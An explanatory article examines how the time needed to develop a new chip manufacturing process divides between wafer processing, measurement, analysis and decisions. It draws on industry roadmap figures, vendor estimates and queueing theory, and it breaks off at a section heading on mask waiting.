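# How much of the time needed to develop a chip manufacturing process goes to wafers, analysis and decisions

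## How a new chip process is developed, one experiment at a time

A process node is one generation of the technology for making computer chips, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". These names once referred to the size of features on the chip, in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but today they are little more than trade names. A new node typically fits more transistors, the electronic switches that do a chip's computing, into the same area, and makes them faster or reduces the power they use. Chip makers need years to develop a new node.

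Engineers have to develop a new chip process by experiment because they can't work it out on paper. They plan an experiment, run silicon wafers through the fab (the factory that makes the chips), measure them, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Each pass through this loop is called a learning cycle, and developing a node (a generation of chip technology) takes a great many of them. Wafers spend part of each cycle being processed or waiting for machines. The rest of the cycle goes to measuring, thinking, meeting and preparing. The division of time between these parts limits how much a faster analyst, human or AI, could shorten development.

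### Layers, lots and yield

Manufacturers build chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, describes the sequence. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film, which is then coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. The light changes the resist so that a chemical developer can wash part of it away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever no resist protects it. Some layers also need ion implantation, in which a beam of charged atoms changes how well the silicon conducts. Cleaning removes the leftover resist and residue before the next layer begins.

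A mask layer is a layer printed through its own mask, and the length of a process is usually measured in mask layers. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Making one takes thousands of individual steps, according to Li.

Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of up to 25. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of yield data from five chip plants, Bohn (1995) noted that a large plant may have several thousand lots in process at once. Even the processes of that time had about 1,000 variables under the engineers' control and a similar number in the environment, and these variables interacted. A small change could help at one step and do damage twenty steps later, so engineers test changes on wafers before adopting them.

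The main measure of a process is its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. (Bohn calls this die yield, to distinguish it from line yield, the share of wafers that get through the fab without serious damage.) Losses compound across steps, so if each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 percent of the chips unharmed, only about 37 percent would work at the end. New processes usually start much lower. Bohn cites one new product whose yield stayed near zero for several months, and another whose yield rose fourteenfold in two years. Engineers raise yield by finding the causes of failure and removing them one after another, which is called yield learning.

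### From research to volume production

Michael Jamiolkowski, then chief executive of the software company Coventor, told Semiconductor Engineering that a development programme has three phases. The first is research, which explores what might be possible. In the second, technology development, engineers turn a device that works once into a process that can make a billion of them. The third is manufacturing, which ramps the finished process up to volume. He said that a product may take about four years to reach the market, and that much of the hard work happens during technology development.

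Process development uses two kinds of experiment. A short loop runs only the few steps under study and takes one to three months, according to Jamiolkowski. A full loop runs the whole process, typically to make a test chip. Test chips are made for measurement rather than sale, and carry structures such as rows of transistors, long chains of contacts and blocks of memory. Jamiolkowski said that test chips came out about once a year and that a node needed three or four rounds of them. A team that ran its short loops one after another could complete between 16 and 48 of them in four years.

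This is a vendor's account from the 2010s, when 3 nm was still an unknown. Coventor, now part of the equipment maker Lam Research, sells software that simulates wafer processing, so it benefits if customers think real wafers are slow. Still, the recent history of the 2 nm node fits the outline fairly well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chip maker, started research and development for 2 nm in 2019. TSMC reported that the node entered the development stage in 2020 in its annual report for that year, but gave the date as 2021 when it told shareholders about the node a year later. In both documents, TSMC described the work as designing test chips, making masks and running pilot wafers.

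By 2024 TSMC was setting up the baseline, the standard version of every step against which engineers compare a change. It was also raising yield and checking reliability, and the first customer completed a chip design for the node. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). That was about six years after the first research and four or five years after development started. TSMC planned to have five fabs ramping up 2 nm production in 2026 and said yield was improving faster than it had at 3 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

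The phases overlap, and so does work on successive nodes. In 2025, 2 nm went into volume production while its developers were still moving from consolidating the baseline to raising yield. That same year, TSMC was setting up the baseline for its next-generation node, A14, and running exploratory studies for later nodes.

Some companies put formal checkpoints between the phases. In the lecture *Process Development and Process Integration of Semiconductor Devices*, Tinker, an engineer who had worked at IBM and Texas Instruments, lists IBM's as T0, T1 and T2, followed by S0, S1 and S2. At T2, an independent group tested the product's function and reliability at length. IBM released the product to manufacturing only at S0.

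### One learning cycle

In every phase, engineers repeat the same loop. David Fried of Lam Research, writing for the trade association SEMI, describes the traditional version, in which a team makes a set of test wafers, analyses them, adjusts the process steps and makes another set, many times over.

One kind of plasma etch cuts narrow holes through a film of silicon dioxide, so that metal can later fill the holes and connect the transistors to the wiring above. Its recipe is a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. Trillions of combinations may be possible. Engineers typically test on the order of a hundred, according to Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. For that study, six process engineers attempted a simulated version of the task. They chose four recipes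 at a time on average, and in 95 percent of their choices they changed only one or two settings. Testing a hundred recipes in batches of four would take 25 cycles for a single etch step.

Suppose some holes made with the present recipe stop short of the bottom, and the team wants to try more power. It plans a split lot, in which groups of wafers get different treatments at one step so that engineers can compare the results. Of the lot's 24 wafers, eight will get the present power, eight a little more and eight a lot more.

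*Wafer time* begins when the lot starts. All 24 wafers go through the same deposition and lithography. At the etch step, the machine applies a different power to each group of eight, and the groups then continue together until metal has filled the holes. Because the groups share nearly everything except the etch, a difference between their averages probably comes from the etch. Bohn describes the same procedure with a lot split into two halves. *Automated system infrastructure to facilitate design of experiments (DOE) data analysis* (Tandon and Baweja, 2002) describes comparing several splits with a baseline split at Texas Instruments. Wafer time ends when the wafers are ready for the measurement that matters, here an electrical test of the contacts, and it includes all the time the lot spent in queues.

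*Measurement time* runs from that point until the engineers have usable data. A tester sends current through long chains of contacts, and a single hole that fails to reach the bottom breaks its chain. The team may also send one wafer from each group to a laboratory, where technicians cut it and photograph the holes from the side with an electron microscope.

*Analysis time* begins with the data and ends with an explanation. The data might show that the highest power opened every hole but also widened the tops, so that some contacts now touch their neighbours. If the failures instead cluster at the edge of the wafer in all three groups, power is probably not the cause. Sometimes the data are too noisy to support a conclusion. Bohn simulated experiments with real yield data and found that in four of the five plants, a trial had more than a one-in-five chance of missing a three percent improvement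 in yield.

*Decision time* runs from the explanation to the start of the next lot, when wafer time begins again. The engineers might settle on an intermediate power with a different gas flow. Colleagues in process integration, the group that makes the separate steps work together, check that the change won't cause harm elsewhere. Someone approves the experiment, and someone writes the new recipe and the instructions for dividing the lot. All of this work passes between departments. To diagnose a slow development project, teams from the consultancy McKinsey typically follow one or two cycles from first idea to final decision and look for delays.

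### Adding up the cycles

If every cycle had to wait for the one before it, the length of a programme would be:

total time = number of cycles × (wafer time + measurement time + analysis time + decision time)

A team can finish sooner by shortening its cycles or by needing fewer of them, but the first can work against the second. Engineers who cut an analysis short may save a week, then guess wrong and need another cycle.

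In *Faster learning cycles*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson divides the cycle differently, into time to question, time to answer and time to decision. Taken literally, time to answer covers the formula's wafer, measurement and analysis time. Time to question, spent framing and setting up the next experiment, and time to decision, spent on review and approval, both fall within the formula's decision time. Hutcheson's example of time to answer, however, involves only measurement time. Some chip makers centralised or outsourced their analytical laboratories to save money, and the average wait for an answer rose from a day or less to one or two weeks. Hutcheson also thinks that long waits cause further delay, because researchers lose their train of thought and need time to recover it.

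Hutcheson argues that much of development is serial, so with each cycle a firm that waits two weeks for an answer falls 13 days further behind a rival that waits one day, and is a quarter behind "after only 7 days". The seven-day figure assumes that the rival completes a cycle every day, which leaves no time to make wafers. If each cycle also included 60 days of wafer time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fast firm would need 427 days to complete seven cycles. The slow firm would still finish 91 days later, but that is only about a fifth longer. Hutcheson concedes that actual events were less tidy than the original calculation.

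Real programmes also overlap their cycles. Jamiolkowski spoke of perhaps 50 wafers a day for experiments, which is two full lots. If a short loop takes one to three months, a team with that allowance starts roughly 1,500 to 4,500 wafers before the first results come back, and its engineers spend that time analysing earlier lots and planning later ones. Hours worked, hours elapsed and time on the critical path (the chain of dependent tasks that fixes the finishing date) therefore differ. An engineer may put six hours of work into an analysis that takes two weeks to finish, but this delays the node only if an experiment the node depends on can't proceed without the result.

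## What published figures say about the split

No chip maker appears to have published a measured breakdown of its learning cycles for a current node. The few figures that cover most of the cycle are a roadmap's planning assumptions, a textbook example and a software vendor's estimate. In the roadmap and vendor figures, wafer time takes up roughly half to two-thirds of the total. Researchers have measured wafer time in some detail, but their figures exclude the time after the wafers are finished.

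Without knowing how development time is split among the stages, nobody can tell how much a faster stage would shorten the total. NVIDIA, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported that they had sped up some of the calculations behind masks by 40 to 60 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cautions that this does not make lithography machines, wafer processing or the whole fab faster by the same factor. According to the paper, a claim about end-to-end manufacturing needs data on a fab's work in progress, yield, product mix and spread of cycle times. A claim about development would also need the dates when each experiment moved from one stage of the loop to the next.

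### The industry roadmap

The most explicit figures come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which the industry set out what future nodes would require. Its *Yield Enhancement* chapter (2001) has a table for the ramp, the period in which engineers raise yield from 30 to 80 percent. The process in the table has 25 mask layers and is assumed to take one day per layer, so wafer time is 25 days. Engineers need another 12.5 days to identify and fix each new source of faults, which might be a machine, the chip's design, a test or a bad interaction between process steps.

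A simple formula reproduces the roadmap's count of learning cycles:

cycles per year = (365 − new faults per year × days per fault) ÷ wafer time

With no new faults to trace, a year fits 365 ÷ 25 = 14.6 cycles of 25 days each. One new fault a month, taking 12.5 days to trace and fix, reduces that to (365 − 12 × 12.5) ÷ 25 = 8.6 cycles. Tracing and fixing then take 150 days, or 41 percent of the year, and wafers take the other 215.

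Twelve faults in 8.6 cycles come to about 1.4 per cycle. At 12.5 days per fault, the average cycle lasts a little over 42 days, of which 25 go to wafers and about 17 to faults. The ratio of wafer time to fault time would be two to one only if each cycle turned up exactly one fault.

The roadmap uses the number of cycles in a year to calculate how much engineers must learn in each cycle. Its figures imply that yield rises the full 50 percentage points in a year. That requires a gain of 3.4 points per cycle if there are 14.6 cycles, or 5.8 points if there are 8.6.

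The 12.5 days allowed per fault in 2001 is half the wafer time, a proportion that the industry had to maintain as chips became more complicated, according to the accompanying text. None of these figures is a measurement. The table gauges how hard a fault is to trace by multiplying the density of transistors by the number of process steps. This measure grows 126-fold between 2001 and 2016, while the time allowed per fault rises only from 12.5 to 17.5 days. Engineers would have needed far better tools to keep to that schedule.

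Two years later the proportion had changed. In ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2003), a mask layer takes a day and a half, and tracing and fixing a fault takes as long as processing the wafers. The new table also assumes four faults a year instead of twelve. These are the assumptions and results for the first year in each edition and for 2016:

| Edition and year described | Wafer time (days) | Days per fault | Faults per year | Cycles per year without faults | Cycles per year with faults | Share of year spent on faults |
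|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS 2001, for 2001 | 25 | 12.5 | 12 | 14.6 | 8.6 | 41% |
| ITRS 2001, for 2016 | 35 | 17.5 | 12 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 58% |
| ITRS 2003, for 2003 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 48% |
| ITRS 2003, for 2016 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 4 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 64% |

Both editions cover 2003. For that year, the first allowed 12.5 days per fault and the second 43.5, about three and a half times as many. The second edition also cut the number of faults from twelve to four, so the yearly total rose only from 150 days to 174. With twelve faults, it would have been 522 days. The share of the year spent on faults therefore changed less than the assumptions behind it, but it depends heavily on the assumed number of faults.

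ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2005), the next full edition, no longer gives days per fault or cycles per year, and counts wafers instead. It assumes that a third of the process steps are critical during research and development, and that each critical step needs one lot of 25 wafers. For a process with 543 steps, that makes 4,525 wafers to reach a yield of 30 percent. Going from 30 to 70 percent takes another 9,050, and going from 70 to 85 percent takes 13,575 more. These totals can't be converted to calendar time without knowing how many lots run at once. At the 50 wafers a day that Jamiolkowski mentioned, a team could start the first 4,525 in about three months, but development takes years. The yield improvement per inspection, which might have linked wafers to learning, is marked "TBD" throughout.

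The formula also simplifies the loop in two ways, one of which overstates the delay while the other understates it. First, it assumes that all other learning stops while engineers trace a fault. In practice, experiments overlap, and *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) estimates that one fab could have 50 in progress at a time. The roadmap's 41 percent is therefore too high as an estimate of delay. Second, the formula allows no time for measurement, analysis or decisions in a cycle without a new fault. The figure of 14.6 cycles requires each lot to start on the day the previous one finishes, with the lessons from that previous lot already applied.

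### Coventor's three-month cycle

A later estimate comes from Coventor, which makes wafer-processing simulations. Its article *Semiconductor Process Development*, published in Semiconductor Engineering around 2017, covers finFETs, which are transistors built around a thin upright fin of silicon. One learning cycle for an advanced finFET process can take three months. Processing the wafers takes two months, and engineers spend the third characterizing the results, modifying the process and submitting new test wafers.

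According to the article, a fab typically needs 8 to 12 such cycles to get a process ready for production, at $45 million to $50 million each. Run one after another, they would take two to three years and cost $360 million to $600 million in total. TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* (2025) puts process research and development for a leading-edge node at nearly $10 billion. Costs have risen since 2017, but a gap that large suggests that Coventor's count leaves out much of the work. As Coventor's chief executive, Jamiolkowski gave two other counts, three or four rounds of test chips and 16 to 48 short loops, and neither matches the 8 to 12 cycles.

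Coventor's figures of two months and one month have the same 2:1 ratio as the 25 and 12.5 days in the 2001 roadmap, but this doesn't confirm the ratio because the figures cover different things. Coventor's one month covers everything between finished wafers and the next lot, including measurement, analysis and decision time. The roadmap's 12.5 days cover a single fault, and an average cycle has more than one.

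The figures also agree less well when they describe the same period. For 2016, the 2003 edition of the roadmap projected a wafer time of 58.5 days, very close to Coventor's two months, but it allowed another 58.5 days for each fault, about twice Coventor's one month. The 2001 edition projected a two-to-one ratio of wafer time to fault time for 2016, as Coventor did, but both of its figures were little more than half of Coventor's. With a fault every month, the 2001 edition's assumptions left only 42 percent of the year for wafers.

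Coventor benefits if wafer time looks long, but its two-month figure isn't obviously too high. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put wafer fabrication at an average of about 12 weeks in 2021 and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, as *Between Spark and Silicon* notes. If a development lot took 14 to 20 weeks and the other work still took a month, wafers would account for 76 to 82 percent of the cycle. Development lots may move faster because they get priority or skip part of the process.

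The other month is just as uncertain. The one- or two-week wait for laboratory results that Hutcheson described would alone take up a quarter to half of it, while a company with its own laboratory nearby might wait only a day. The wafer share could therefore differ between two companies developing much the same process, even if their fabs were equally fast.

### Full runs and short loops

The split also depends on how much of the process an experiment has to run. Bohn and Lapré give a hypothetical example with 30 layers that each take two days. Engineers think something in layer 10 is making the chips slower and have an idea for fixing it. They take an ordinary production lot that has just finished layer 9 and treat 14 of its wafers with the new method and 10 with the old. This saves them the 18 days a new lot would need to get that far.

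If engineers can judge the result only on finished chips, the wafers still need 21 more layers, which take 42 days. Bohn and Lapré add "a few more" days for setting up the experiment and testing. If that means three to five days, processing the wafers takes about 90 percent of the total. This total excludes the time needed to interpret the result and agree on what to do next.

A short loop changes how the time is split. If the engineers know how the fault arises and can detect it with a test structure straight after layer 10, they can run the trial and measure the structures in a few days. They also avoid the random differences that later layers would add, so a real effect is easier to see.

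Suppose that the short loop takes four days, including measurement, and that explaining the result and preparing the next experiment takes a week (an invented figure). That week would be almost two-thirds of the cycle, compared with a seventh if it followed a 42-day run. A faster analyst would make much more difference to the short loop, provided that an early measurement predicts how the finished chip will behave. Engineers still have to check that on the first full lots.

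Jamiolkowski puts a short loop at one to three months, far longer than a few days. He may have been counting the whole cycle, or experiments with many more steps. Either way, a single percentage for "development" would mix experiments with very different splits, and it would depend on how many of each a programme ran and which of them delayed it.

### What companies have measured

Chip makers can time their own experiments. *How the Incumbent Can Win*, a study in *Management Science*, used data from all the industry's major competitors on projects that each introduced a major new generation of process technology. When companies took an evolutionary approach to improving their products, success was associated with experience of earlier projects and with the minimum time needed for one experimental iteration. When they took a more revolutionary approach, success was associated with research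 experience and the capacity to run experiments in parallel. The study treats each iteration as a single length of time, so it helps to show that speed matters but not which part of the iteration determines it.

*Getting Mo(o)re out of semiconductor R&D* (Bauer, Grawert and colleagues, 2011) describes the consultancy McKinsey's work for five clients. One foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, cut its technology development time from 30 months to 21, and a memory maker cut its own from 47 months to 25.3. The programmes changed how people planned projects, divided up engineering work and ran meetings.

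These savings probably include some wafer time, because better-prepared projects need fewer cycles. If the number of cycles and the wafer time per cycle had both stayed the same, the foundry must have spent at least 30 percent of its original schedule on things other than wafer processing, and the memory maker at least 46 percent. The figures also come from a firm describing its own successes. Still, the memory maker saved almost 22 months in a programme aimed mainly at organisation, which is a reason to doubt that wafer processing determines the whole schedule.

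Measurements of wafer time are more direct. Pierce and Yost (1995), in *Cycle time metrics for R&D semiconductor wafer fabrication*, studied a pilot line at Motorola's research laboratory in Austin, Texas. They broke down cycle time, added up the hours wafers spent in queues, and compared actual with theoretical time for the whole line, areas such as etching and ion implantation, types of equipment, and individual recipes. The study is relevant because the line was built for development, but its "cycle time" covers only the time wafers spend in fabrication. The breakdown shows where lots are waiting but leaves out the time engineers spend waiting for an explanation or an approval.

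Recent work is also limited to wafer time. In the lot data from *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026), the average lot takes 23.4 days. Processing that adds value makes up 20.2 percent of this, and waiting in racks or queues another 28.8 percent. Individual lots range from under 10 days to more than 45, so one number describes even wafer time poorly. The model that TechInsights sells for planning new processes is narrower still, because it calculates the fastest possible time for a wafer, as if every machine were free when the wafer arrived.

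In the table below, "remainder" means measurement, analysis and decision time combined, except where a narrower meaning is given. The roadmap percentages are shares of a year with the assumed number of faults.

| Source | Year | Phase of development | Wafer share | Remainder | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce and Yost | 1995 | Research and development pilot line | Breakdown within wafer time only | Not covered | Measured |
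| ITRS | 2001 | Ramp from 30% to 80% yield | 59% | 41%, for tracing and fixing faults | Assumed, as a planning target |
| ITRS | 2003 | Ramp from 30% to 80% yield | 52% | 48%, for tracing and fixing faults | Assumed, as a planning target |
| Bohn and Lapré | 2011 | Improving an existing process | About 90%, before analysis and decisions | About 10%, for setup and testing only | Assumed, in a hypothetical example |
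| Bauer and colleagues | 2011 | Technology development at a foundry and a memory maker | At most 70% and 54%, if wafer time and the number of cycles did not change | At least 30% and 46%, on the same condition | Inferred from savings reported by consultants |
| Semiconductor Engineering (Coventor) | About 2017 | Preparing a finFET process for production | 67% | 33% | Vendor's estimate |
| *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* | 2026 | Wafer manufacturing | Breakdown within wafer time only | Not covered | Calculated from lot data |

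## Why a wafer takes months to process

Wafers take months to process because they spend most of their time in the fab waiting. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering reported that an advanced logic process had 600 to 1,000 steps or more, and that a lot would need 80 to 85 days to go through a 7 nm process. With 1,000 steps, that is an average of about two hours per step. But the optical lithography machines of the time could expose 275 wafers an hour, or a full lot of 25 wafers in less than six minutes.

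Step counts have since risen. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association gave a maximum of 1,400 steps, while *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, from Tom's Hardware, gives about 5,000 for a modern process, though the two probably don't count steps the same way.

### What happens at each step

Overhead vehicles carry the lots from machine to machine in closed boxes. In a large fab, the rail can be 10 kilometres long, with several hundred vehicles on it. The next machine is often busy when a lot arrives, so the box goes into storage or waits at the machine. When the lot's turn comes, a robot takes out the wafers one at a time. Many machines work in a vacuum and can only take in wafers through an airlock.

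jms_embedded, in *Durations of process steps*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, asked how the time divides between types of step. According to the replies, exposures and many etches take minutes, while polishing, furnaces and some kinds of deposition are much slower. A machine for ion implantation may treat up to 500 wafers an hour and a polisher 60 to 80. The deep holes in some memory chips can take an hour of etching per wafer. One contributor thought that the longest part of a step was often the wait to get through the airlock.

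A wafer can't move on until every wafer in its lot is done. Robert Leachman, who studies fabs at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that each wafer may need only a minute in the lithography scanner, the machine that exposes it, but 45 minutes can pass between the start of the lot and when a robot can take the lot away.

Furnaces and some other machines treat several lots together, so the first lot to arrive may have to wait for the rest of the batch. The lots then reach the next machine together, and most of them have to queue there, according to FabTime (2006), a newsletter from a company that sold software for managing fab cycle times.

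Lots also wait for people. A lot goes on hold if a measurement looks wrong or if the plan calls for an engineer to check the wafers before the next step. INFICON, which bought FabTime in 2024, advises fabs to alert more than one person to a planned hold, presumably because the lot may otherwise sit until one particular engineer responds.

Raw process time is the time a lot would need if it never waited for a machine. One contributor to the SemiWiki thread said that the average lot takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as that, so it would spend 60 to 71 percent of its time waiting. Another replied that good scheduling software should easily get the ratio below 2.5 if nothing in the fab has broken down. jms_embedded estimated a raw process time of 5 to 16 hours per mask layer by dividing published total times by an assumed ratio, so the estimate isn't independent evidence of how long lots wait. For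 a process with 80 layers, it comes to between 17 and 53 days.

### Days per mask layer

Fabs usually express their speed in days per mask layer, which is the time a lot spends in the fab divided by the number of mask layers in the process. The measure lets engineers compare long processes with short ones, because each layer repeats a similar sequence of steps, often on the same machines. In 2017 Leachman put the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best fabs at 0.8.

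Semiconductor Engineering's totals for each node are based on about one day per layer, the fast end of Leachman's average range. At a day and a half per layer, a 7 nm process would take 120 to 128 days instead of 80 to 85.

Other surveys found slower fabs. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, collected figures going back to the 1990s. Logic fabs took 1.8 to 3.3 days per layer between 1992 and 1995, and five fabs took 1.4 to 2.8 days in 1999 and 2000. A 2010 survey found an average of 2.5 days, and an engineer at Qualcomm gave a figure of 1.5 to 2 days in 2019. The figures cover different kinds of fab but show no clear improvement after 2000. The number of layers roughly doubled between 28 nm and 7 nm, which accounts for most of the increase in wafer time.

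Some of those extra layers came from the limits of optical lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so chip makers split them between two or more masks. Using two masks roughly doubles the time for a layer, and three triples it. One method of making very fine lines and then cutting them to length can take 60 operations.

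Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a much shorter wavelength and can print many of these patterns in a single exposure. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes the EUV machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could shorten the cycle time at 7 nm by at least a month.

That saving seems to have disappeared at later nodes. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 5 nm process at about three months, not far below the 100 days that Semiconductor Engineering had projected for 5 nm without EUV. SemiAnalysis expected 3 nm to take much longer, partly because each wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures. A fab with ten EUV machines could process only about 15,000 such wafers a month, or roughly 60 to 75 exposures an hour per machine, including downtime. The optical machines were rated at 275. EUV removes many steps but adds a slow and very expensive machine where queues can easily form.

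The most specific figure for 2 nm comes from Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that plans to start mass production in 2027. It gives 120 days as the typical turnaround and promises 50, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus benefits if its rivals appear slow, but 120 days is about 17 weeks, in the middle of the Semiconductor Industry Association's range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If the process has 100 mask layers, it is also 1.2 days per layer, which is ordinary.

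| Process | Mask layers | Days in the fab | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | About 40 | Semiconductor Engineering, 2017 |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | About 60 | Semiconductor Engineering, 2017 |
| 7 nm without EUV | 80–85 | 80–85 | Semiconductor Engineering, 2017, as a projection |
| 5 nm without EUV | 100 | Up to 100 | Semiconductor Engineering, 2017, as a projection |
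| 5 nm at TSMC | Not given | About 90 | SemiAnalysis |
| 2 nm, typical | Not given | 120 | Rapidus, 2025, reported by van Gerven |

TSMC's inventory figures give only a rough indication of how long its wafers take to process. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said that inventory had risen by 7 days to 87, mainly because of the 2 nm ramp. Unfinished wafers count as inventory, so a long process raises the figure. But it also includes raw materials and finished chips, and it covers every node TSMC makes.

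Customers may wait far longer for an order than the wafers take to process. The lead time reported in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year* (Tsai, 2026) runs from order to delivery and includes waiting for a place in the production schedule, so it is a poor guide to how fast a lot moves once it has started.

### Why the queues are so long

The simplest rule about queues is Little's law:

average cycle time = lots in process ÷ lots started per month

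If a fab has 12,000 lots in process and starts 4,000 a month, each lot takes three months on average. To cut that to two months at the same output, the fab would have to keep only 8,000 lots in process. Little's law, which gives these figures, holds as long as lots finish at about the same rate as they start. It doesn't explain why the fab has 12,000 lots in process.

For that, engineers use an approximation for the average wait at a single machine, known as Kingman's formula:

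waiting time = [(arrival variability + process variability) ÷ 2] × [utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)] × process time

Utilization is the share of available time that the machine spends working. Each variability term is the variance of either the times between arrivals or the times to process a lot, divided by the square of their average. A term is 0 if all its times are identical, and the arrival term is 1 if lots arrive completely at random.

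Suppose an etching machine needs one hour per lot and both variability terms are 1. At 80 percent utilization, the formula gives 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the average lot waits four hours before its hour of etching. At 90 percent, the wait is nine hours. The machine does only an eighth more work, but the average lot takes ten hours to get through this step instead of five.

Spare capacity matters this much because the machine needs it to catch up. If the etcher breaks down for three hours while running at 80 percent utilization, 2.4 hours of work pile up. After the repair, new work takes up 48 minutes of every hour, which leaves 12 minutes for the backlog, so clearing it takes 12 hours. At 90 percent utilization, recovering from the same breakdown takes 27 hours.

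Longer outages cause disproportionately more delay. A six-hour outage creates twice the backlog of a three-hour one, and that backlog takes twice as long to clear, so the total delay is four times as great. INFICON therefore advises fabs to focus on making breakdowns shorter rather than rarer, especially for machines that have no substitute.

A second machine also shortens the wait, because when two identical etchers share one queue, a lot can go to whichever is free first. The table gives the average wait as a multiple of the process time. Its last column comes from the standard result for two machines with random arrivals and process times.

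| Utilization | One machine, both variability terms 1 | One machine, both variability terms 0.5 | Two machines sharing a queue, both variability terms 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 9.3 |

Fabs could avoid most of the waiting by starting fewer wafers. Lercel noted that at very low utilization a fab can run at its raw process time. But SemiAnalysis estimated that an EUV machine cost about $150 million, and owners don't want to leave such machines idle. A typical compromise is to leave about 15 percent of a machine's available time free, according to INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025). In the newsletter's example, a fab with high variability has to limit its busiest machines to about 80 percent utilization to keep lots from taking more than three times their raw process time.

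The formula describes one machine under simple conditions, and real fabs are more complicated. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* compared queueing theory with a year and a half of factory data, grouped into about 2,200 weekly observations by type of equipment. Variability in process time had the strongest correlation with cycle time, but it was only 0.13 overall and ranged from −0.24 to 0.83 for individual types of equipment. Utilization had a correlation of −0.10, so cycle times tended to be slightly shorter when equipment was busier, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

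INFICON thinks busy machines get more staff and attention, which offsets part of the wait. The data also left out how full the batches were and how many different recipes each machine ran. A correlation that pools very different machines is a weak test of the formula, because a change in utilization affects the wait greatly near 100 percent and very little near 50 percent. The formula still explains well why a crowded fab is slow, but predicting the wait in a particular fab also requires measuring the other factors that affect it there.

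### Experiments in a working fab

The figures so far describe mainly production lots, which follow a settled recipe. A development lot may take longer even when it has priority, because its route is less predictable. FabTime lists several reasons. Process times for new recipes aren't yet standardized. Engineers split lots and merge them again, and some lots consist of a single wafer. Operators may have to call an engineer to approve the next step, and lots are more likely to be put on hold. In a hypothetical case, 20 approval stops of half a day each would add ten days.

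Cycle time also tends to start high and fall as a process matures, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so developers do their experiments when wafers take longest to process.

Development lots also slow down production lots. Running development lots in a production fab was consistently among the ten most common answers in FabTime's informal survey of what lengthens cycle times. They make process times less regular, which lengthens the queues for production lots. Experiments can also occupy a machine for long periods, with much the same effect as a breakdown. Running a furnace nearly empty to process one urgent lot wastes capacity that the lots behind it may need.

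Some fabs reserve machines for development, often to protect the yield of production wafers. If two etchers share a queue and run at 80 percent utilization, with both variability terms equal to 1, the average lot waits 1.8 times its process time. If the fab then reserves one etcher for development, at 70 percent utilization, and uses the other for production, at 90 percent, development lots wait 2.3 times their process time and production lots wait 9 times theirs. Both groups wait longer, although the fab has the same machines and the same amount of work.

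FabTime's analysis of the delay is qualitative. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes what happened at two companies, under the pseudonyms Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics.

Supreme developed a new memory process in a small development fab that had only one each of several critical machines. Queues soon formed, so both ordinary lots and experiments took longer. Finished chips had to be packaged abroad, where Supreme's small test batches got too little priority. This delayed the reliability tests, which needed packaged chips. The development team saw long cycle times in the fab and in packaging as a critical obstacle.

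In the third year, when the project was already late, Supreme's managers also began making chips for sale in the development fab. This may have delayed the project further, because engineers had to install new equipment and train new operators before they fully understood the process.

The project finished about a year late, partly because of queues. It was also delayed because about 90 percent of the process steps were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 percent, and because Supreme kept changing the design of the memory cell. The study doesn't break down the delay by cause.

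Multiplex avoided the shortage of machines by building a fab for each new process and using it first for development and then for early volume production. By the time Multiplex transferred a process to its main factories, this hybrid fab was making up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's development fab. Multiplex could afford several machines of each type because it spread their cost over wafers it would sell. As a result, experiments spent less time in queues, and engineers discovered problems that appear only at high volume.

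In a wider statistical analysis that Appleyard and colleagues summarize, however, companies that used separate development fabs reduced defects more successfully, particularly if the development fab was on the same site as the production fab and had identical equipment. The lesson from Supreme is more about having enough machines than about separating development from production.

The study is 30 years old, and processes then had far fewer steps. But when a critical step depends on a single machine, a breakdown still stops every experiment that needs that machine.

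### Waiting for a mask

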